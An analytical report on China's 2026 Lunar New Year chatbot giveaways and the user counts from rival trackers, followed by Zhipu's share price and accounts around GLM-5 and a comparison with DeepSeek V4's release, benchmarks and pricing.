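Baidu started on 26 January, with 500 million yuan in cash for people who used its Ernie assistant. Tencent followed on 1 February with 1 billion yuan for users of Yuanbao. Both handed out "red envelopes", the digital version of the cash gifts that people exchange at New Year. Yuanbao went straight to the top of Apple's free app chart in China and stayed there for five days, according to Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026). ("Tofu buns" is a mistranslation of Doubao.)

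Alibaba replaced it on 6 February by giving away 25-yuan coupons, which anyone could use to order tea or another drink through Qwen with no minimum spend. The coupons also covered groceries, cinema tickets, flights and hotels. TRT World's *AI driving New Year consumer demand in China* reports that Qwen took more than 10 million orders in nine hours and its servers crashed. By the end of the holiday, Alibaba had counted nearly 200 million orders, about half of them for drinks.

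Alibaba had announced a budget of 3 billion yuan. Morgan Stanley thinks it spent more than 5 billion, because 200 million orders at 25 yuan each come to 5 billion before advertising. This assumes that every order used a full coupon.

ByteDance relied on television to promote Doubao. During the state broadcaster's New Year gala on 16 February, Doubao gave viewers cash and 100,000 prizes, including robots and drones, which Morgan Stanley values at about 1.5 billion yuan. ByteDance counted 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao that day. Without a definition of an interaction, it is hard to tell from that figure how many people used the chatbot for anything other than the giveaway.

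The companies were competing to become what Asia Society calls the "default AI entrance", the app people open first when they want something done. Alibaba and Tencent had competed in a similar way over payment apps a decade earlier, as the analyst George Chen recalls in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026).

### Two very different counts

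AICPB and QuestMobile, two of the firms that estimate app use, both rank Doubao first but disagree about which app came second. The AICPB figures below for daily active users come from Pan and Goh. The QuestMobile column uses Morgan Stanley's figures. Their peaks for Doubao and Qwen match those that Michigan Public attributes to QuestMobile.

| | AICPB | QuestMobile |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao, before | About 25 million | 84 million |
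| Doubao, peak | Over 100 million (16 February) | 144.5 million (16 February) |
| Qwen, before | Under 10 million | About 17 million |
| Qwen, peak | 30 million (16 February) | 73.5 million (7 February) |
| Yuanbao, before | 20 million | About 7 million |
| Yuanbao, peak | 50 million (16 February) | 40.5 million |

Which app came second depends mostly on which estimate of Qwen's peak is used. By QuestMobile's count, Qwen had nearly caught up with Doubao on 7 February, when Doubao had 78.7 million users, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). AICPB's count for Qwen never exceeds 30 million and peaks nine days later.

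Alibaba reported 120 million orders in six days, or 20 million a day, which allows a rough check of the two user counts. If each customer ordered once a day, at least two-thirds of AICPB's 30 million users must have ordered, compared with about a quarter of QuestMobile's 73.5 million. Two-thirds seems high even though the tea was free, so QuestMobile's figure is more plausible, but some people may have ordered several times a day.

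AICPB's starting figure for Doubao also looks too low. QuestMobile had counted 155 million weekly users in December. If only 25 million people opened the app on a typical day, the average weekly user opened it on

$$\frac{25 \times 7}{155} \approx 1.1$$

days a week, which is hard to believe of China's most popular chatbot. QuestMobile's 84 million gives 3.8 days. Doubao's audience therefore probably didn't quadruple during the holiday, as AICPB's numbers imply. On QuestMobile's, it grew by 72%.

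The starting figures for Yuanbao may differ partly because AICPB's is from early February, when Tencent was already handing out cash, and Morgan Stanley's is from January.

### Why the trackers disagree

Outside trackers can't see the companies' servers. They generally observe a sample of phones and scale up the result. Suppose that a tracker follows 1 million phones, that 8% of them open Doubao on a given day, and that China has 1 billion phones in use. The tracker would report 80 million users, with a standard error of

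$$10^9 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{10^6}} \approx 270{,}000.$$

Chance can't explain a gap of 43 million with a sample of roughly that size. The trackers must have sampled different kinds of people or counted different things.

The apps attracted different people. Diandian Data found that many of Qwen's users were aged 24 to 30, that nearly half of Yuanbao's were 31 to 40, and that Doubao had an unusually large share of people over 50. Caixin reported that nearly half of Qwen's orders came from county-level towns. A tracker with too few young people in its sample, or too few phones outside the big cities, could miss much of Qwen's growth and still measure Doubao's use with rough accuracy.

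Counts of Ernie's users depend heavily on what a tracker includes. Baidu said on 10 February that Ernie's monthly users had quadrupled since the giveaway began, but Morgan Stanley found that Ernie's daily users had been falling all year and never exceeded 826,000. Both could be right, because Baidu also builds the assistant into its main search app, and a count of the separate Ernie app would leave out those users. TechNode (2026) notes that QuestMobile counts standalone AI apps separately from assistants inside other apps and on phones. This distinction also affects counts for Doubao and Yuanbao, which people can also reach through Douyin and WeChat.

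Download charts measure new downloads rather than use. On 17 February, the day after its record, Doubao was only third on Apple's free chart in China, behind Yuanbao and a health app from Ant Group, presumably because most people who wanted Doubao already had it.

Tencent says Yuanbao has more than 50 million daily users, which agrees with AICPB's figure. But AICPB published a week after Tencent, so the two figures may not be independent. A third tracker, MoonFox, also ranks Yuanbao second, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026).

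I would trust only the findings that don't depend on the choice of tracker. Doubao had the most users, all three apps grew quickly and then lost users after 16 February, and Yuanbao lost the largest share.

### Who kept the users

AICPB rated Qwen best at keeping its new users, because it still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, 73% of its peak. AICPB credited Qwen's "practical, everyday use cases", but Alibaba's coupons for free tea are a simpler explanation. Alibaba had extended them several times, eventually to 3 March, so the giveaway was still running when AICPB measured retention.

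Qwen's users also spent less time in the app. Morgan Stanley has the daily average falling from 6.3 minutes per user to a low of 3. If that low came at the peak of 73.5 million users, and the original 17 million were using Qwen as much as before, the newcomers spent an average of

$$\frac{73.5 \times 3 - 17 \times 6.3}{73.5 - 17} \approx 2$$

minutes a day, about long enough to order a drink. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who normally used Doubao, told Michigan Public that he had done just that. "After that, I didn't use it again," he said. Doubao's users cut their time by only 15%, to 8.7 minutes.

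Monthly counts from after the coupons ended are a better test. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) cites figures from the tracker Xsignal showing that Qwen rose from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million. Qwen therefore kept, or replaced, 39% to 47% of the 250 million users it had gained. If Alibaba spent 5 billion yuan, as Morgan Stanley estimated, each of those users cost it 42 to 51 yuan, or about $6 to $7. That would be cheap for a regular user, but many of Qwen's users did not use the app regularly.

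| | Monthly users, May (QuestMobile) | July (Xsignal) | September (QuestMobile) | Uses per person, September (QuestMobile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 529 million | 419 million | 72.0 |
| Qwen | 167 million | 177 million | 158 million | Under 20 |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 139 million | 123 million | 65.9 |

The May figures come from TechNode and the July figures from 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*. The September user counts come from 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*, and the September figures for how often people used each app come from 李 (2026), in *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*. Xsignal's total for Doubao is much higher, at least partly because it includes the website.

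Doubao kept its lead after the holiday. Its monthly users rose by nearly 60% between January and June, according to Xsignal, and numbered around 500 million in every month from March. Yuanbao, by contrast, had fallen below 100 million monthly users by June and was still losing users in August, according to 杜, 罗 and 任 (2026), in *AI应用月报*.

DeepSeek ran no comparable giveaway. It had been China's most-used AI app in March 2025, according to *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告*, reposted by 天天值得买 (2026). Doubao overtook it later that year, helped by users leaving DeepSeek, about 40% of whom moved to Doubao, according to QuestMobile data in Sacra's *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win*. Qwen passed DeepSeek during the 2026 holiday, by MoonFox's count, and was still ahead in September. Qwen's lead over DeepSeek is probably the clearest lasting change the giveaways made to the rankings.

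However, Qwen leads DeepSeek only in number of users. Multiplying September's users by uses per person gives about 30 billion uses for Doubao, about 8.1 billion for DeepSeek and at most 3.2 billion for Qwen. DeepSeek was used more than two and a half times as much as Qwen, despite having fewer users and no free-tea promotion. Since June, uses per person had risen 5.8% for DeepSeek and fallen 6.1% for Doubao.

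All these apps grew while the market itself was expanding quickly. QuestMobile counted 546 million monthly users of standalone AI apps in September, 82% more than a year earlier, so Doubao would probably have gained users without the gala. By then QuestMobile thought the contest to be people's first AI app was nearly over. Over the summer, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba had also begun competing with agents for office work. In August, Tencent's WorkBuddy became the first of these agents to pass 10 million monthly users.

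### The regulator's warning

On 13 February, during the giveaways, China's market regulator summoned Alibaba, its delivery service Taobao Flash Sale, Tencent, Baidu, Douyin, JD and Meituan. It told them to rein in their promotions, obey the laws on prices and unfair competition, and avoid cutthroat rivalry (Cheng, 2026, *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions*).

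The regulator's statement, which Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (2026) gives nearly in full, doesn't mention AI. The law firm CMS writes in its *China regulatory update* that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI red envelopes. The timing and most of the companies called in fit that explanation. But the regulator had also called in JD, Meituan and Alibaba's delivery arm in 2025 over a food delivery price war, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). Qwen's tea promotion could have raised both concerns, since Alibaba was subsidising tens of millions of deliveries to promote a chatbot.

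The next day, the regulator published antitrust guidelines that cover selling below cost, among other things. They had little visible effect on the giveaways. Alibaba said on 17 February that it would extend its promotion, and Baidu's ran until 12 March.

Regulators later acted against online platforms over other matters. In April the market regulator fined seven of them a total of 3.6 billion yuan for food safety violations. In June Beijing's city regulator called in several shopping sites, partly because some had spent less on subsidies than they advertised, the South China Morning Post reported. CMS lists no penalty for an AI giveaway.

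### Two contests in one holiday

The new models can explain little of the growth in users. According to QuestMobile, Qwen's user numbers peaked nine days before Alibaba released Qwen 3.5. Yuanbao's audience more than doubled by any count, though Tencent had released no major new model. Doubao gained more than 60 million users on the night of the gala, two days after ByteDance launched Seed 2.0, but the gala explains a jump in a single evening much better. Diandian Data credits Seedance 2.0 with keeping Doubao's downloads high afterwards. This is plausible, but the model's effect is hard to separate from that of the app's recent advertising on national television.

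A new model can bring in users without a giveaway. Kimi's monthly users rose 62% in July, to 42 million, after Moonshot released K3. The company had to stop taking new subscribers because it was short of computing power. But Kimi still had less than a tenth of Doubao's users.

Zhipu and MiniMax were hardly in this contest. Zhipu sold mainly to Chinese institutions and programmers, and MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad. Neither had a shopping site, a messaging service or a place at the gala, so even a much better model would not have brought them close to Doubao's user numbers. They competed for developers instead. In that market, MiniMax's M2.5 and Moonshot's K2.5 did best on OpenRouter, and GLM-5 sold out.

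ByteDance's giveaway depended on a broadcast with a fixed date, which slightly strengthens the evidence that the company planned its launches around the holiday.

In January 2025 DeepSeek won over both the public, with a free app, and developers, with open weights. Alibaba came closest to trying the same in 2026, with a popular app and an open model, but most of the people who rushed to Qwen came for the coupons.

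## What share prices and company accounts show

Investors had few direct ways to bet on the holiday launches. ByteDance and Moonshot have no listed shares, and Alibaba's share price depends mostly on shopping and cloud computing. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January, sell little except their own models, so their share prices should reflect investors' views of GLM-5 and M2.5 fairly directly, although several other factors also affected the prices.

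### Zhipu's shares before and after the launch

Zhipu's shares started rising well before GLM-5 came out. The listing price was HK$116.20, and by 20 January the shares had closed at HK$207.40 and had reached HK$263, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). Prices marked "about" in this table are calculated from reported percentage changes.

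| Date (2026) | Price (HK$) | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January (listing price) | 116.20 | – |
| 20 January | 207.40 | – |
| 6 February | About 224 | – |
| 11 February | About 312 | – |
| 12 February | 402 | +29% |
| Last close before the holiday | About 508 | – |
| 20 February | 725 | +42.7% |
| 23 February | About 560 | −22.8% |
| 12 March | 555.50 | −8.9% |

The press gave very different figures for the rise in Zhipu's share price at the launch, mostly because the price was moving so fast. *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the shares rose by as much as 42% and closed 29% higher on Thursday 12 February, the day Zhipu announced GLM-5 in China. Hugging Face's figure of 34% was probably taken during that day's trading.

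The weekly figures differ for the same reason. Bloomberg's gain of "about 70%", in The Star, corresponds to a price of roughly HK$380, which the shares passed through on Thursday. By Friday afternoon the gain was around 120%, with a high of HK$492, according to Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026). Deep News' *AI Firm's Stock Soars 138% in Five Days, A-Share Listing Advances* gives more than 138% at Friday's close. The last hour and a half of trading could explain the difference, or the two outlets may have used slightly different starting prices.

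Zhipu's shares fell 22.8% on Monday 23 February, the day after the company apologised to subscribers. They had jumped 42.7% to HK$725 on the previous trading day, as Deep News' *AI Powerhouse Unveils Groundbreaking Model with Four Major Innovations* reported, so over the two days they rose about 10%. By late Tuesday morning they had regained most of Monday's loss, trading at HK$674.50, according to ET Net. Some of Monday's sellers were probably taking profits from Friday rather than reacting to the botched rollout, though Zhong notes that the wider Hong Kong market rose that day.

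According to Bloomberg, MiniMax's shares gained around 40% in the launch week, a third of Zhipu's gain. MiniMax released M2.5 within a day of GLM-5, at a much lower price, and it did better than GLM-5 on OpenRouter. A comparison of the two models therefore does not clearly explain why Zhipu's shares rose so much more.

### Why the model cannot take all the credit

JPMorgan began covering Zhipu that same week and set a year-end target of HK$400 for its shares. From a starting price of HK$224, that meant a gain of

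$$\frac{400}{224} - 1 \approx 79\%.$$

The shares had gained 80% by Thursday's close, which put them almost exactly at JPMorgan's target price. The target alone could explain the rise, but the bank presumably had GLM-5 in mind when it set the target, so daily prices cannot separate the effect of the target from that of the model. The shares had already risen 39% by Wednesday's close, before Zhipu's announcement in China, though by then many developers suspected that Pony Alpha was GLM-5.

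Few of the company's shares were available to buy. Zhipu sold about 43 million of its 446 million shares in its listing, including the extra shares its underwriters took in February. Slightly more than half of the total were not listed, according to ET Net's *Super Quote* (2026). Many of the remaining listed shares probably could not trade either, because a six-month lock-up ran until 8 July, according to The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026). When perhaps a tenth of a company is for sale, a modest number of eager buyers can move the price a long way, and the company's market value is calculated by applying that price to all its shares.

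Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée told Bloomberg that many of the buyers were individuals, drawn to Zhipu and MiniMax because they were among the first Chinese model developers to list. Buyers also had other news to react to, as Zhipu was preparing a second listing, in Shanghai, and Bloomberg reported that investors were positioning themselves for a release from DeepSeek. Buying Zhipu because a competitor is about to launch a strong model makes sense for investors who treat Chinese AI as a single bet.

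The same thing happened in December. MiniMax released a new flagship, M4, on 3 December. Its shares rose more than 40% at one point the next day, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), and closed up 17%. Zhipu had launched nothing that day and faced a stronger competitor, yet its shares were up more than 12% early in the session, according to 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*. They closed up just over 2%, while Hong Kong's main technology index fell 1.4%, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026).

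The share prices also bear on whether this was a second DeepSeek moment. In January 2025, DeepSeek moved the share prices of other companies, above all Nvidia. In the week of GLM-5's launch, the buying was concentrated in the new model developers, and Bloomberg reported that the Hang Seng Tech Index barely moved. Investors decided that Zhipu was worth more but, as far as these prices show, did not change their minds about the rest of the industry.

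### What Zhipu earned

Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, issued under its new legal name, Z.AI Co., reports revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million), up 400% from a year earlier. Almost all the growth came from what the company calls its open platform and API, which includes pay-per-token access and the GLM Coding Plan. That business's share of revenue rose from 15.2% to 86.5%.

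That comparison leaves out the second half of 2025. Zhipu's full-year revenue was 724.3 million yuan, 26.3% of it from the API business, and its gross profit was 296.7 million yuan, according to Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited Stock Price*. Subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year totals gives the middle column.

| Million yuan | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
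|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 533 | 954 |
| Open platform and API | 29 | 161 | 825 |
| Models on customers' premises | 162 | 372 | 129 |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 37.7% | 26.4% |
| Gross margin, API only | −0.4% | About 22% | 24.6% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers, which for an AI company is largely computing. Zhipu's was

$$\frac{95.4}{190.9} = 50.0\% \quad \text{and then} \quad \frac{251.6}{953.9} = 26.4\%.$$

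A fall like that usually means that a company is cutting prices or losing control of its costs. Zhipu's main explanation is that it now sells a different product. Installing a model on a bank's own servers earned a margin of 59.1% in early 2025, because the customer supplies the hardware, while Zhipu made nothing on its API. Had both margins stayed where they were while the mix of business changed, the overall margin would have dropped much further:

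$$0.865 \times (-0.4\%) + 0.135 \times 59.1\% \approx 7.6\%.$$

The better API margin added back almost 22 points. The older business's margin fell to 37.9%, which took away about 3 points. Zhipu says it became more selective about such projects and that some customers moved to its cloud service. It may also have lost some customers to free models, including DeepSeek's, but the accounts don't show this.

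The change in mix may partly reverse by the end of the year. Zhipu's revenue from installations more than doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second, so some installation customers probably sign or pay late in the year.

### What it lost

Zhipu lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 12% less than a year before. The loss shrank because the company's listing removed a debt from its accounts in January. Early investors had held shares that they could make the company buy back, which accounting rules treat as a debt, and the rising value of those shares added 429 million yuan to the loss in early 2025. Excluding changes in the debt's value and the cost of paying staff in shares, the loss grew 12%, to 1.96 billion yuan.

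Research cost 2.13 billion yuan, more than twice as much as Zhipu earned in revenue. Pay for all 981 permanent employees, including those outside research, came to 482 million, so at least three-quarters of the research budget went on something other than salaries, presumably computing above all. Gross profit covered about 12% of it. At the API's margin of 24.6%, Zhipu would need

$$\frac{2.13}{0.246} \approx 8.7 \text{ billion yuan}$$

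of revenue every six months to pay for its research alone, nine times what it had. Research budgets tend to grow too.

Some of the operating figures that Zhipu reports alongside its accounts are hard to reconcile with those accounts. Zhipu says its cost per token has fallen 80% since the start of the year and its average API price has roughly doubled. In 2025 it spent about 81 yuan to supply 100 yuan worth of API access. If both claims applied to the whole business, it would now spend about 8 yuan, and its margin would be over 90%. The operating figures may run to the end of August, two months beyond the accounts, and the 80% may describe only Zhipu's newest and cheapest way of running a model. Later accounts should show whether the margin rises accordingly.

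### How much of the growth came from GLM-5

Zhipu's API revenue was already growing before GLM-5. It rose about 5.5-fold from the first half of 2025 to the second, and 5.1-fold in the following half-year. Most of the improvement in the API's margin had also happened by December. Zhipu made the 2025 gains with GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 and a subscription that it was already rationing in January.

GLM-5 was also the company's newest model for only about six weeks, from 11 February until GLM-5.1 reached subscribers around 26 March. Suppose that API revenue grew steadily through the half-year at a daily rate $g$, enough to multiply it by 5.1 in 181 days. Counting from 1 January, GLM-5 was newest from day 41 to day 84, and the share of revenue from that stretch is

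$$\frac{e^{84g} - e^{41g}}{e^{181g} - 1} \approx 0.17, \qquad g = \frac{\ln 5.1}{181}.$$

That is about 140 million yuan, or $20 million. The estimate could be too high, because many developers were still using older models in those weeks, or too low, because some kept using GLM-5 afterwards. It is still small compared with the rise in Zhipu's shares, which added nearly HK$100 billion ($12 billion) to the company's market value on 20 February alone.

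This calculation understates the case for GLM-5. Growing fivefold from 161 million yuan is harder than from 29 million, and Zhipu did it while raising prices and spending 15% less on marketing than a year earlier. Without a new model in February, some of its customers would presumably have switched to Kimi K2.5, M2.5 or Qwen 3.5, as developers on OpenRouter do. GLM-5 looks like one of several releases that sustained the growth, more important than a routine update but less than a turning point.

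Zhipu says that "every sharp increase in revenue occurred after – not before – model capabilities improved". That is probably true, but Zhipu released six versions in about eleven months, so any revenue increase in that period would have come soon after a release.

Zhipu's growth rate is also high partly because its API business was small to begin with. The same rate would be more significant at MiniMax, which had an established consumer business abroad.

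### Turning the share price into money

A company gets no cash from a rising share price until it sells new shares, and Zhipu sold very few in February. It waited until July to sell more, after an even wilder rally. On one Monday in June, shortly after the release of GLM-5.2, the shares reached HK$2,980 before closing at HK$2,410. Chang and Feng put the company's value at more than HK$1 trillion ($128 billion). In *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, Li (2026) asked whether investors were pricing "a real technology shift or a thin-float capital-market fever".

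Zhipu moved to sell new shares as soon as the lock-up ended. It was offering them by 9 July, and the price rose on the news, according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026). Investors usually dislike such offers because each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company. Zhipu sold 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each and raised HK$31.4 billion, about $4 billion. The same shares would have raised HK$2.3 billion at the listing price and HK$8 billion at the closing price on GLM-5's launch day. Three-quarters of the money therefore came from the rise in the share price after that day, which owed more to later models and market sentiment than to GLM-5.

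The rally was over by September, when Zhipu completed another financing of about $5 billion, with roughly $2 billion in shares and $3 billion in convertible bonds (TechNode, *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models*, 2026). The company's monthly filing, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), shows that the number of listed shares grew by about 22 million after the July sale. If all of these were sold in the September placement, Zhipu got around HK$710 per share and sold slightly more shares than in July for half as much money.

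A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price, which for Zhipu's bonds is HK$892.50. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$426.20 on 6 November, according to ET Net's *Stock Quote* (2026), so lenders would have no reason to convert at that price. Unless the shares more than double, Zhipu will have to repay 20.14 billion yuan when the bonds fall due in 2027, about 21 times its revenue for the first half of 2026.

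The November price puts Zhipu's value at

$$487.6 \text{ million shares} \times 426.20 \approx \text{HK\$208 billion},$$

or about $27 billion. (ET Net's own figure, HK$112 billion, counts only the listed shares.) That was 82% below the June close and only 6% above the close on the day Zhipu announced GLM-5 in China. Investors who bought in July had lost nearly three-quarters of their money. The value in early December could easily be quite different, since the shares swung by more than 11% in a day several times in late November.

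### What the money changed

At the start of 2025, observers doubted that start-ups such as Zhipu could survive against a competitor that gave its models away. Zhipu has since raised about $9 billion in two months, enough to cover losses at its first-half rate for 15 years. The money won't last that long, because Zhipu intends to spend it on larger models and more computing. Some of that spending began before the money arrived. Zhipu's advance payments, mostly for computing, rose from 116 million yuan in December to 1.24 billion in June. Computing power is probably the most useful thing it could buy, since it ran short within hours of launching GLM-5.

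Unlisted rivals could also raise money. Moonshot preferred private investors, and DeepSeek was reportedly seeking $7.4 billion in August, less than Zhipu raised between July and September. The $74 billion valuation DeepSeek sought was nearly three times Zhipu's value in November. DeepSeek's low prices did not deter investors from backing its competitors.

The models have grown along with the budgets. MiniMax's M2.5 was the small, cheap model among February's releases, with 230 billion parameters if it was the same size as M2. M4 has 2.74 trillion, with 66 billion active for each token, and MiniMax used a fifth as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the initial training. Outside China, M4 costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, compared with $0.15 and $1.20 for the slower version of M2.5. M4's prices are close to what Zhipu charged for GLM-5 when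 it was one of the more expensive Chinese models. MiniMax still plans to release the weights, but few companies could afford to train a competitor.

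## DeepSeek V4 and Zhipu's later models as a comparison

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, 66 days after Lunar New Year. It posted a preview around noon in Beijing, hours after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 (Liu, 2026, *China's DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release*). Zhipu released four more flagship versions of GLM between late March and November, also well away from the holiday. If February's launches succeeded because of their date, these later ones should have done worse.

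### What DeepSeek released

V4 comes in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Both have a context window of a million tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5, but only about a fifth more active ones.

V4's long context depends on a change to the sparse attention that Zhipu had borrowed for GLM-5. V4 first compresses its cache by merging neighbouring entries, then picks out the relevant ones. If it merged entries four at a time, the indexer would have a quarter as many to score. V4 also uses a second kind of attention, which compresses the cache much further and then looks at everything that is left. DeepSeek reports that at the full million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing per token and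 10% of the cache memory that V3.2 would need.

DeepSeek also changed the final stage of training. V3.2 had gone through a single round, but for V4 DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, then used them as teachers for one combined model. Zhipu had ended GLM-5's training with a similar distillation step two months earlier. DeepSeek credits the method to other researchers, so it may not have got the idea from Zhipu.

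### Why V4 was late

DeepSeek did not comment when the news agency AFP asked about the missing model in April. All the explanations for the delay come from other people.

The most common explanation for the delay is that DeepSeek was adapting V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for them, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). The account had an obvious reason to favour this explanation, because it presents an awkward delay as a step towards national self-reliance.

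Other sources confirm that the work took place. TechCentral.ie's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026), an AFP story from two weeks before the launch, cites a report by The Information that V4 could run on Huawei's latest chips. Five people with direct knowledge told The Information that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others were ordering large numbers of those chips to prepare for V4. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* reports that DeepSeek also worked with the chipmaker Cambricon and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access. Huawei announced "full support" for V4 on the day it came out.

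It is less certain that this work caused the delay. DeepSeek could have released the weights for Nvidia chips, which most of its users abroad have, and added Huawei support later, so waiting for Huawei would have been a choice. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed the model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, writes that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips "reportedly at Beijing's direction". That would explain a decision to wait, but he does not say who reported it.

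AFP quoted two people outside DeepSeek who thought chips were slowing the company down. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said that moving to Chinese chips would take "substantial re-engineering". Stephen Wu, founder of the fund Carthage Capital, blamed the lack of Nvidia's best hardware.

In January, the South China Morning Post's source, who was right about nearly everything else, said the model's growing size had delayed its training. Both explanations could be true. DeepSeek may have finished training late and then needed weeks to make such a large model run well on Huawei's chips.

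Nobody has established which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek said it used Huawei's. McGuire notes that the technical report doesn't identify the chips, and that American officials say DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia ones. Nvidia told The Information it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "farfetched". Gordon may have confused training with inference, as some websites did with GLM-5.

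### Test results and prices

DeepSeek was unusually modest about V4. In the technical report, it estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months" in reasoning. On public tests of agents, the area most of its Chinese competitors were working on, it puts V4-Pro level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but found it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen, V4-Pro looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

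Most of the disagreement came from tests that DeepSeek had left out, some of them private. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, the three scored 46%, 63% and 79%. On public mathematics tests, V4-Pro scored 96% or 97%, about the same as the others. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that the American agency chose them to favor American models.

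Price comparisons depend on what a customer does with the model. V4-Pro cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. McGuire writes that it was more expensive than GLM-5.1, which cost $1.40 and $4.40. This is true of new input but not of output, and agents read mostly cached text. A week after the launch, V4-Pro cost $0.0145 per million cached tokens, while GLM-5.1 cost $0.26. With V4-Pro, OpenCode Go's average request of 420 new input tokens, 66,000 cached ones and 200 tokens of output would cost

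$$\frac{420 \times 1.74 + 66{,}000 \times 0.0145 + 200 \times 3.48}{10^6} \approx \$0.0024,$$

and with GLM-5.1

$$\frac{420 \times 1.40 + 66{,}000 \times 0.26 + 200 \times 4.40}{10^6} \approx \$0.0186.$$

V4-Pro was therefore nearly eight times cheaper for a coding agent. DeepSeek had cut some prices in the first few days, so McGuire may have been looking at the earlier prices.

V4-Pro's cost advantage over American models was far smaller than the 20 to 50 times DeepSeek had claimed for R1. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

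DeepSeek also did not have enough chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers. It expected to lower the price later in the year, once Huawei was making more of its new Ascend 950 processors. Zhipu had faced the same shortage in February.

### "Landed flat"

Three days after the launch, the consultancy Trivium China wrote in *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) that V4 had "landed flat" because it clearly lagged the leading American models and might not even beat the best Chinese ones. Trivium still considered it a step forward for China, since DeepSeek's published research shows other Chinese companies how to work with few chips and move away from Nvidia.

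DeepSeek had driven down American companies' share prices in January 2025, but this time its Chinese competitors' shares fell. Zhipu and MiniMax each lost more than 9% on the day, while SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips, rose 10%. The following Monday, after DeepSeek cut its prices, Zhipu fell another 3.4% and MiniMax another 10%, according to Invezz's *DeepSeek price slash fuels competition, hits Zhipu, Minimax* (2026).

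According to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek 'Shocks' Knowledge Atlas and MINIMAX-W* (2026), JPMorgan thought investors had overreacted. It argued that if Huawei's chips could run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, computing would become cheaper and more plentiful for every Chinese developer. Zhipu's shares recovered. Gordon's figure of a 700% rise since the listing implies a price of around HK$930 in late April, and the shares reached HK$1,993 on 29 May.

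In February, some investors bought Zhipu's shares because they expected a release from DeepSeek. By April, either they had stopped treating Chinese AI as a single investment, or they were more worried by V4's low prices than impressed by its quality.

The three fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agreed that V4 was not another R1. McGuire and Jessica Brandt both put the American lead at about seven months. Michael Horowitz argued that V4 still mattered because countries gain from AI when their companies and governments use it widely. A good model that is cheap and open can therefore matter more than the best one, he argued, especially in poorer countries, where the best American models may be too expensive. He pointed out that Chinese models already have more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones.

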